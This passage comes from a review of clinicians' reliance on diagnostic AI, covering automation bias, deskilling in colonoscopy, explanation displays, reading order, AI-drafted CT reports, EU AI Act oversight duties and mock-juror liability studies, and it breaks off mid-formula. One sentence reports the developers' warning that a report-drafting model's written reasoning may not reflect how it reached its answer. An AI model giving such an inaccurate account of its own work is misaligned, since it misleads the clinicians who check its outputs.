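The fall in the rejection rate could mean that radiologists learned to accept accurate outputs, or that they stopped checking. Either change could lower the rate from 30 to 12 per cent. In one hypothetical hospital, 88 of every 100 positive outputs are real clots. Its radiologists reject the 12 false alarms and 18 of the real clots in the first year, but only the false alarms in the second, when they are right about all 100. In another hypothetical hospital, 70 of every 100 positive outputs are real clots. Its radiologists reject only the 30 false alarms in the first year but accept 18 of them in the second, and 18 patients get blood-thinning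 drugs they don't need.

The researchers also mention that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the AI, to avoid missed diagnoses and liability. Other changes could have contributed. The average radiologist read 10.4 of these scans a month after the software arrived, up from 5.3, and may have become better at finding clots. The supplier also integrated the alerts more closely with the reading software. The yearly figures are averages across sites that started at different times, so they depend partly on which sites were included.

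The number of clots diagnosed does not answer the question. The AI flagged 10.7 per cent of scans, so if radiologists accepted another 18 per cent of its positive outputs, they would make about two more diagnoses per 100 scans. The researchers saw no clear change in the share of scans with a diagnosed clot, but that share ranged from 7 to 14 per cent from month to month, so they could have missed an increase that small. Even a clear increase would not show whether the extra diagnoses were correct.

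Death rates are no more helpful. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3 to 5.1 per cent, a difference of more than five standard errors, although the paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged. The rise may have had nothing to do with the software, because the period with AI included the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of its scans came from emergency departments.

The fall in rejections also seems to conflict with the theory that self-efficacy shapes reliance. If using AI raised radiologists' self-efficacy, and higher self-efficacy made them hold to their readings, they should have rejected its outputs more often. The theory could still be right if their trust in the software grew faster than their self-efficacy, or if their self-efficacy did not change.

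### Patients who were scanned again

To learn how disagreements turned out, the researchers looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. Only 1,375 of 35,896 did, and the radiologist and the AI had disagreed on the initial scan for very few of them. The published percentages imply that only the radiologist had found a clot in about 48 patients, and only the AI had in about 26.

Of the 48 cases in which only the radiologist had found a clot, 54 per cent had a second scan on which neither the radiologist nor the AI found one, and 31 per cent had a second scan on which again only the radiologist did. Of the 26 cases in which only the AI had found a clot, 65 per cent had a second scan on which neither found one, and 31 per cent had a second scan on which both did. None of the 26 had a second scan on which only the AI found a clot.

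A negative second scan doesn't show that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have dissolved the clot. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36 per cent of the patients who returned. A positive second scan is just as hard to interpret, since a new clot may have formed.

The patients who had follow-up scans were also not typical. About 9 per cent of patients in whom only the radiologist had found a clot were scanned again, compared with under 4 per cent of those in whom neither the radiologist nor the AI had found one. Doctors probably rescanned patients who still had symptoms or whose first result was doubtful. The second reading was also not independent of the first, because the same software analysed both scans and the radiologist could have known the earlier result. Some disagreements disappeared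 on the follow-up scans, but this does not show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. To determine that, experts would have to reread the original scans without knowing what either had concluded.

### Warnings after a normal reading

A German breast-screening study, PRAIM, came much closer to recording how radiologists respond to an output that contradicts their reading, because the software warned them only after they had judged a mammogram to be normal. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

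In German screening, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI-supported software. The software tagged about 60 per cent of mammograms as normal in the list of cases waiting to be read. If a radiologist entered a normal reading for a mammogram the software had classed as highly suspicious, a "safety net" warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

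The software classed 3,959 mammograms (1.5 per cent) as highly suspicious. Radiologists had read 2,233 of these as normal. The software showed a warning for each of those, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of the warnings (48 per cent).

| Decision | Mammograms | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |
| Radiologist rejected the warning | 1,156 | Not reported | Not reported |
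| Consensus conference held despite a "normal" tag | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |

The 204 cancers were about one in eight of those found in the AI group, and 142 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have found some of them without a warning.

The radiologists may have been right to reject half the warnings, although doing so resembles automation neglect. At least 9 per cent of the warnings concerned a cancer, compared with 0.6 per cent of all mammograms in the AI group. Accepting a warning led only to a discussion at first, which makes rejection harder to justify. But the radiologists may have recognised most of the false alarms. They accepted about 95 per cent of the correct warnings if 1 per cent of the rejected warnings concerned a cancer, and about 64 per cent if 10 per cent did. Eisemann and colleagues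 planned to check for later cancers among these women after two to three years.

In Germany, 24 per cent of these warnings led to a recall, compared with only 4.6 per cent of women flagged by the AI alone in the screening trial. The German software warned about very few mammograms, which may have made each warning more credible. It also prompted the radiologist for a decision, so nobody could overlook a warning.

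Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms the software had tagged "normal", 30 seconds on untagged ones without a warning and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. Tagged mammograms were probably easier to read, but radiologists may also have searched them less thoroughly. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may reduce false alarms by exploiting automation bias. A wrong tag could also mislead radiologists, as missing marks misled the readers tested by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists still found 20 cancers on tagged mammograms, although the reader who wasn't using the software may have found some of them.

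After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it (17.6 per cent more, 95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). The recall rates were about the same. But this was not a randomised trial, and radiologists could choose which software to use for each mammogram. Some used the AI software to read the mammograms tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

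These radiologists had practical reasons for not using the AI-supported software on difficult cases. It initially could not enlarge all four images together, and it did not share marks reliably with the programs their colleagues used at the consensus conference. From a usage log alone, they would appear to have avoided AI on these cases, perhaps because they trusted themselves more.

### Unaided performance after using AI

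If radiologists search less thoroughly when AI is available, they may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence for such a loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark polyps on the screen during the examination. The centres then used the AI on some dates and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without it before and after its introduction.

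Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after the familiarisation period, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients examined without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said they had assumed that experienced clinicians would be less affected.

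*Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss, and there are good reasons to doubt this one. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or rushed. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose real skill in three months, though they might change their habits.

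The workload rose mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The mix of patients may have changed as a result, in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The fall was also largest in the centres that had found the most adenomas before, which would be expected if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance.

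The detection rate with AI, 25.3 per cent, was also below the rate before its introduction, though the difference was not statistically significant. A loss of unaided skill does not easily explain this unless the doctors had also become less attentive when the software was on. A change in patients or workload would explain both results. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per patient before and 0.063 after).

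In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and give more attention to others. For example, a doctor might watch every frame less closely but take more care to bring the whole bowel wall into view. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if people can no longer cope when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

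A newer Norwegian trial did not find a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

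| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. But for the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had many more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

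The results may also differ because of when the researchers tested the doctors. In Poland, the same doctors alternated between days with and without AI. In Norway, the last phase began after the software had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have an effect that disappears some time after people stop using it. Such an effect would be more a change of habit than a loss of ability. They also cite a 2026 study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline over three years.

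Searching for polyps with a moving camera differs from reading a scan, so none of this shows that radiologists lose skill. But a similar change of habit is possible wherever software helps people search.

### When confidence and skill diverge

None of the colonoscopy researchers measured the doctors' belief in their own ability. If that belief rises while skill declines, doctors will handle disagreements with AI worse than before.

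Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right about 90 per cent of patients and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the radiologist is right half the time. Now suppose that after several years the radiologist's unaided accuracy has slipped to 85 per cent, but frequent agreement with the program has convinced them that it is 95 per cent. They would expect to be right in about 68 per cent of disagreements but would actually be right in 39 per cent. They would therefore hold to their own reading more firmly, even though they should defer to the program more often than before.

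Conversely, a radiologist who is still 90 per cent accurate but has come to believe the figure is 80 per cent would expect to be right in only 31 per cent of disagreements with the AI, and would give up many correct readings.

While the software is running, a radiologist may not notice either change. According to Bandura's theory, radiologists who credit the software with a success should be less likely to become overconfident. But a radiologist who sees the alert while still reading the scan may not know whether they would have found the clot without it.

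## Tests of explanations, reading order and training

To help radiologists accept correct AI outputs and reject wrong ones, hospitals can change what the software shows, when it shows it, and what radiologists learn about it beforehand. A change that only makes radiologists follow the software more often will raise accuracy when the software is right and lower it when the software is wrong, so a useful trial has to measure accuracy in both cases.

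### Boxes and comparison images

An explanation should give the radiologist something to check. If the software reports pneumonia and draws a box on the X-ray, a radiologist who overlooked a faint shadow can find it there, and one who sees only normal lung inside the box has a reason to reject the output. The box helps only if it is less convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

In 2022, researchers tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and three quarters of them residents. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", a fictional AI tool described as performing about as well as experts. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the relevant part of the image. The others saw a global explanation, which showed the patient's X-ray next to a typical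 example of the suggested diagnosis.

| | Box on the image (local) | Comparison image (global) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was correct, especially with findings that were hard to see. When ChestAId correctly reported a rib fracture, 64 per cent of physicians who saw a box gave that diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw a comparison image. The others did not follow the advice, probably because they could not find the fracture.

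The 2.5-point loss after wrong advice could be due to chance. Treating every answer as independent gives a rough 95 per cent confidence interval of 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Even if the loss were 11 points, boxes would be better overall if the advice were right for more than about 60 per cent of patients.

Boxes were therefore the better of the two explanations, but there is no sign that they helped physicians catch mistakes. With either explanation, physicians who received wrong advice made a wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time. Physicians agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether the advice was right or wrong. The box may have made correct advice easier to check. But physicians using the boxes to look for errors should have slowed down when the advice was wrong, and there was no detectable slowdown.

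The experiment had no group without explanations and did not record what the physicians thought before they saw the advice. It therefore cannot show how many correct readings they gave up (1 − *k*) or how many wrong ones they corrected (*s*). Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images by hand, so real software might produce less helpful ones.

The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how confident physicians felt or how useful they found the advice. Asking radiologists which display they prefer may therefore be a poor way to choose one.

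An explanation can also be accurate while the diagnosis is wrong. For example, software might correctly point out a shadow at the base of the lung but wrongly call it pneumonia. A radiologist who checks the explanation finds the shadow and may take it as support for the diagnosis. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares textual and visual explanations, correct explanations of wrong AI advice misled people into agreeing with it, and incorrect explanations of correct advice also worsened their performance.

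### Heat maps and stated confidence

A heat map can show which parts of an image most influenced the software's diagnosis. If the software reports a broken wrist but the map highlights a label in the corner of the image, the reader should doubt the result. A stated confidence level should help the reader decide how much weight to give the output.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-ray images, and 54 radiography students to judge whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed an abnormality. Participants saw each image alone and then with a heat map. After all the images from an examination, they saw the software's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The researchers collected the data in 2021 and deliberately used a system that performed poorly on hospital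 images. It was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Participants and AI diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | After heat map | After diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Correct diagnoses from the software helped both groups about equally, while wrong ones seemed to harm students' performance more than radiographers' (a fall of 9.6 points against 4.3). Students also said more often that the software's diagnosis had changed their minds (33 per cent against 19). This fits the earlier evidence that experience protects against automation bias, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

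The heat maps did not help. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66 to 58 per cent after participants saw the map, then rose to 72 per cent after they saw the diagnosis. This may be because the software produced a map for every image, including those it classified as normal. Participants could not tell whether a highlighted area had counted for or against an abnormality until they saw the diagnosis.

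Some of the final gain may have come from seeing more images rather than from the AI. The first two accuracy figures are for single images, but the last is for whole examinations of two or more images, and a fracture that is hard to see from one angle may be obvious from another. However, extra views should have helped whether or not the AI was right, and accuracy fell when it was wrong, which suggests that the AI's diagnosis did influence participants. Forty of the 94 participants used a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic workstation, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to performance in a hospital.

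The software's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors. In two examples from Rainey and colleagues, the software was 99.3 per cent confident in a wrong diagnosis and 83.6 per cent confident in a correct one, so a reader who gave more weight to the more confident output would have been misled. Software's confidence needs to match its accuracy as much as a radiologist's does, and it can stop matching when a hospital's images differ from those used to develop the software.

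An earlier study, *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), tested radiographers who also interpret images. The radiographers agreed with the software's diagnosis in 26 of 30 presentations, but disagreed with its heat maps for abnormal examinations 46 per cent of the time. Evidently they could accept a diagnosis without accepting the heat map meant to explain it. Only two participants said that all the AI feedback together would make them change their decision.

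### Step-by-step reasoning

A written explanation could help a radiologist find the step where the software went wrong. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, an article on the website HealthManagement, describes an experiment in which radiologists received advice from GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. The researchers did not remove GPT-4's mistakes from the advice. One group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a third saw detailed reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

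Radiologists who saw the detailed reasoning were the most accurate overall. They may have spotted more of GPT-4's mistakes, or the reasoning may have persuaded them to accept more of its correct answers, but overall accuracy doesn't show which. The second would be less reassuring, because misleading explanations made medical students less accurate in a study by Teng and colleagues.

### Tutorials about the software's mistakes

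A radiologist who knows which mistakes the software tends to make can examine the outputs most likely to be wrong and accept the others more readily. Some radiologists at the German hospital had taught themselves to do this by learning which grey values caused errors in their stroke software. A tutorial could teach the same thing from the first day.

In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024), Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues tested two tutorials on 17 specialists and three residents from seven Dutch hospitals. Both tutorials used three CT scans to show obvious cancers, harmless spots that the software had marked, and nodules that it had missed. One only presented this information, while the other also asked four questions about the software and gave feedback on the answers.

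Each participant then assessed seven CT scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with AI, for a total of 140 assessments. Half the participants also saw a description of each nodule's size, solidity, edge and location, as an explanation of the software's estimate that the nodule was cancerous.

| Assessment | Changed after AI | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodules | 27 of 140 | Added a nodule (23) |
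| Probability of cancer | 32 of 140 | Raised it (24) |
| Follow-up advice | 12 of 140 | Recommended an earlier scan or test (8) |

Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanation significantly affected how often participants changed an assessment. Every participant received one of two tutorials, so the study cannot show whether having a tutorial makes a difference. The researchers designed the study to detect a large difference, such as 30 per cent of assessments changed in one group and 10 per cent in the other, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

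Participants' average score on an 11-question test of the software's abilities and limits rose from 5.7 to 8.6 after the tutorial, but did not rise further after they used the software. Radiologists may therefore not learn this just by using a program, at least not over seven scans. Participants' trust did not change significantly after the tutorial, and the study does not show whether those who understood the software better also judged its outputs better.

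The software and the participant found exactly the same nodules in only 26 of the 140 assessments. In most of the other 114, participants kept their own nodule count. They may have been right to, because the software marked at least one false nodule on four of the seven scans. Ewals and colleagues did not check whether the added nodules were real.

The follow-up advice agreed with the guidelines in 94 assessments without AI and 100 with it. Participants corrected seven wrong recommendations and abandoned one correct one. All seven corrections involved patients with cancer, so the improvement is not clear evidence of a benefit. Software that just makes radiologists more cautious will tend to improve their advice about such patients, but the same caution could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy people.

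The explanations reduced trust. Some participants noticed that nodules with similar descriptions received different cancer estimates, and wondered why. Ewals and colleagues suggest that this loss of trust may have been appropriate, since the software may have been inconsistent. But two radiologists had written the descriptions, and the software had not used them. Its estimates may have been based on other features, so different estimates for similarly described nodules did not necessarily mean that the software had made a mistake.

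The software's confidence was also easy to misread. It labelled its confidence that a nodule was cancerous as low, medium or high, but "high" meant only a 38 per cent probability. A radiologist who took the label literally would have given the output far too much weight. The display also showed the percentages, but participants found them hard to interpret.

### Feedback on one's own accuracy and prompts to reconsider

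To resolve a disagreement with the software, radiologists need to know about the software, but also how often they make mistakes themselves and on which kinds of scan. Learning whether their unaided readings were correct could also make them more confident where they are reliable and less confident where they are not, because in Bandura's theory personal experience of success and failure is the strongest source of self-efficacy.

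*Are You Really Sure?* found some promise in calibrating people's confidence, but its task was not medical. In radiology, an average score would be of limited use because it does not show which scans a radiologist has misread. Separate results for faint nodules, old strokes or dense breast tissue would help more, but each would rest on fewer cases.

A prompt to reconsider is meant only to make the radiologist look again before finishing. The safety net in German breast screening works this way. The study did not compare the safety net's warnings with a plain request to look again, so some of the benefit may have come from the second look itself. Such warnings cannot correct a mistake that the software also makes. These warnings appeared only after a radiologist had read the mammogram as normal, so they could not stop a radiologist from recalling a healthy woman.

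### Before, during or after the reading

If the AI output comes before the reading, it can direct attention to a lesion the radiologist would otherwise overlook, but it can also anchor their judgement. If the output is visible during the reading, its marks can guide the search, but unmarked areas may get too little attention. Radiologists who commit to a reading first avoid both problems, but they may then defend that reading against a correct output, and AI saves them no time on the scan.

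Anchoring also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a radiologist and a program are each right about 90 of 100 patients, and their errors are unrelated. If the radiologist reads first, the two agree about 82 patients on average and are both wrong about one of them. If the radiologist instead sees the output first and adopts it for 40 per cent of patients without forming a separate view, they agree about 89 patients and are both wrong about between four and five. A radiologist who did not notice the anchoring would feel reassured more often, but the share of agreements that are wrong would have risen from about 1 in 82 to 1 in 19.

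In two small experiments, however, reading order made little difference to the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists in Pesapane's study followed wrong advice about equally often in either order, and the novices tested by Jussupow and colleagues were not significantly more accurate when they committed to a view before seeing the advice.

Radiologists with different levels of self-efficacy might still need different reading orders. Reading the images before seeing the software's output could protect a trainee who would otherwise adopt its answer, but it could make a very confident senior radiologist less willing to accept a correction. Neither experiment was designed to test this.

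Reading order also affects how well the results of the explanation trials apply to hospitals. The physicians who used ChestAId looked at the X-ray before they saw any advice, and the participants in the heat-map and lung-nodule studies gave their own answers first. A box or heat map already on the screen when the radiologist opens the scan may have a stronger effect. One product can also use more than one order, as the German screening software did with its tags and warnings.

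### Reports drafted by AI

An AI-drafted report covers the whole reading task, while a mark or a score covers only part of it. A radiologist who opens the draft before studying the scan has no reading for it to confirm or contradict, so neither *k* nor *s* can be calculated. They can check each sentence against the images, but the draft has no sentence to check for a finding it leaves out. Researchers could instead measure how many false statements radiologists delete and how many missing findings they add.

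*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a model that drafts reports on CT scans of the chest and abdomen and explains its reasoning in text. The developers, many of whom work for the chip maker NVIDIA, also ran a small study in which two experienced radiologists each interpreted ten CT scans, eight of them abnormal. The radiologists first read each scan without AI and then, after a short distraction, reviewed it with the model's reasoning and a draft report that they could copy and edit.

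The radiologists reported an average of 26 minutes per scan without AI and 13 with it. But they had already read each scan once when they received the draft, so some of the saving must have come from familiarity, as Myronenko and colleagues acknowledge. If radiologists followed the study's procedure in practice, they would spend 39 minutes on each scan. To save time, they would have to shorten or skip the independent reading, which the study did not test. A possible compromise is to note the main findings first and then edit the draft.

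The study did not measure diagnostic accuracy. The two radiologists rated their increased confidence at 4.70 out of 5 on average. In all 20 responses, they fully agreed that they would re-examine a scan if the AI disagreed with them. But this question was hypothetical, and the teleradiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues had little trust in outputs that contradicted them. The two radiologists said they had missed nothing when reading alone, yet agreed in every case that the AI's suggestions had improved their final decision. They may have meant that the AI improved the wording of the report rather than the diagnosis.

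They were almost certain that the model had not biased them towards a wrong conclusion (4.95 out of 5), but people who have been biased usually don't know it. Their careful first reading would also have protected them from bias.

Tests without radiologists suggest that this protection matters. On 3,630 chest CT scans from a collection not used to train the model, its reports mentioned about half of the abnormalities in the patients' records, averaged over 16 kinds of finding. About half of the abnormalities they mentioned were in the records. Some apparent errors may not be real, because other software extracted the findings from the model's reports and the patients' records also came from written reports. Still, a radiologist who only corrected the sentences in such a draft could leave out many findings.

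The model's written reasoning might not reveal these errors. Myronenko and colleagues warn that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model could describe a careful search of the lung without having carried one out.

### Fitting support to the radiologist

None of these trials adapted the support to a radiologist's self-efficacy or calibration. *Are You Really Sure?* came closest, but it tried to improve calibration across a whole group rather than help overconfident and self-doubting people differently. The calibration findings from chest X-rays suggest that the distinction between them might matter, but Martin could not establish whether overconfidence or self-doubt limited the benefit of AI.

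The ChestAId experiment offers some indirect support for tailoring, because it suggests that the same display can suit one group better than another. When the advice was correct, radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the tool reported low confidence. The other physicians did better with boxes only if it reported high confidence. But the researchers also drew tighter boxes when the stated confidence was high, so either the confidence level or the tightness of the box could explain the difference. Professional group is also not a measure of self-efficacy.

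The lung-nodule study gives a reason to expect only limited benefit from tailoring support to the radiologist. Ewals and colleagues estimated that stable differences between participants accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in whether they changed their assessment of the number of nodules, 20 per cent for the probability of cancer and 7 per cent for follow-up advice. Self-efficacy could explain no more than these shares, unless its effect varied from scan to scan. With only 20 participants the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that the scan and the output mattered more than who was reading. If so, support that responds to the individual case, such as a warning about a type of scan that the software often misreads, may help more than support designed for a type of radiologist.

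## Legal duties, liability and the division of work

Explanations, reading order and tutorials are meant to help a radiologist catch the software's mistakes. European law will require suppliers to provide high-risk AI in a form that lets people catch them. Human oversight is supposed to stop a wrong output from harming a patient, which requires the radiologist to notice a possible error, judge correctly whether it is one, and be free to overrule the software.

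To correct a software error, a radiologist must notice it, judge it correctly and act on that judgement, so weakness in any of these abilities limits how many errors are corrected. If a radiologist notices 80 per cent of the errors, judges 70 per cent of those correctly and acts on 90 per cent of those correct judgements, about half of the errors still get through. A legal right to override the software improves only the last of these percentages.

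### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, version of July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Providers can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the deployer, such as a hospital, to carry out. Both kinds of safeguard must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used.

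Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Earlier evidence suggests how hard each item may be for radiologists.

| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Difficulty in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knowing the limits does not reveal which output is wrong |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Radiologists tend to see overreliance as other people's problem |
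| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | In one lung-nodule study, "high" confidence meant a 38 per cent probability |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Fear of blame may discourage it |
| (e) | Interrupt or stop the system | Stopping it does not settle the case on the screen |

Point (b) requires awareness of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, but it does not require resistance to that bias. The experienced readers who missed unmarked cancers in the British mammography experiment might have known about automation bias and still searched a little less carefully. Paragraph 4 also does not mention automation neglect, although the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Point (d) leaves a radiologist free to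 dismiss every output, which may leave patients worse off.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of writing automation bias into the law and describe the division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. This matters in a hospital because the provider doesn't control much of what produces the bias. The provider can print a warning, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a more general warning that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, although people often judge AI outputs poorly.

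### When the rule reaches medical devices

Most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the category includes any AI medical device that needs an independent conformity assessment under EU device law, and the vast majority do, including diagnostic imaging software.

Article 14 does not apply to them yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed it by a year. This amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. The date for stand-alone systems in other listed areas is earlier, 2 December 2027.

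Even the 2028 date may not hold for Article 14. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit AI Act duties where device law already imposes equivalent ones. A separate Commission proposal of December 2025 goes further. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would keep AI medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, though the Commission could add specific rules later.

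On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform by 28 votes to 3, with six abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, a Romanian news report, says the committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write rules suited to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December, before negotiations with the Council. The TÜV-Verband, whose members are German testing and inspection companies with a commercial interest in independent testing, objected that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

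### Expectations in the United States

In American law, whether clinicians can check software also affects whether it is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from this regulation if professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still regulates radiologists' diagnostic AI, however well its outputs are explained.

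In a 2020 rule, the FDA defined software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images as not intended to replace review by a qualified radiologist. This definition gives the radiologist a role but, unlike Article 14, does not list the abilities the role requires. Both approaches depend on the radiologist being able to tell when the software is wrong, but neither can guarantee that ability.

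### Mock jurors and missed findings

Regulators' rules may matter less to a radiologist than the risk of being sued. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. Participants read about a missed brain bleed or a missed lung cancer and decided whether the radiologist was liable. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells imaging AI, gives the sample as 1,334 American adults.

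Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They were randomly assigned to one of five conditions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the radiologist had used AI that either found the abnormality or also missed it, and some participants were told how often the AI was wrong. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed reports that 72.9 per cent of jurors decided against the radiologist in that case. Many jurors would also blame a radiologist who missed a bleed without any software, so the whole figure cannot be attributed to the AI.

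AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that people judged the radiologist less harshly when they were given information about error rates. This is reasonable, because someone who hears only that the software flagged the scan may think the radiologist ignored a clear warning. If the same person learns that 99 of the software's 108 flags in a screening programme were false alarms, as in the invented example at the beginning, overruling it looks like ordinary practice.

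In March 2026 the researchers published a second experiment, with 282 participants. Its preprint is titled *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*. In the scenario, the AI flagged a brain bleed on a CT scan, but the radiologist judged the scan normal. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused irreversible brain damage. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes two randomised groups. In one group's version, the radiologist interpreted the scan only after the AI had flagged it. In the other's, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result.

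Jurors sided with the patient less often after the double read, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, so jurors were responding to how carefully the radiologist seemed to have worked. In an AJMC (2026) interview, Bernstein called the double read a trade-off because it takes longer. It may protect the radiologist more than the patient, since committing to a view first made no significant difference to novices' accuracy in the think-aloud experiments.

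Participants read only a short description of a case, without the expert testimony and judge's instructions that a jury would hear. The experiments also covered only missed abnormalities, so they cannot show whether jurors would excuse a radiologist for sending a healthy patient for a harmful test because the software had made the same mistake.

### How blame can decide a case

Radiologists do not need to believe an output to follow it. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed bleed 19 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Weighing only the patient's interests, the radiologist should order the scan when

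19*p* > 1 − *p*

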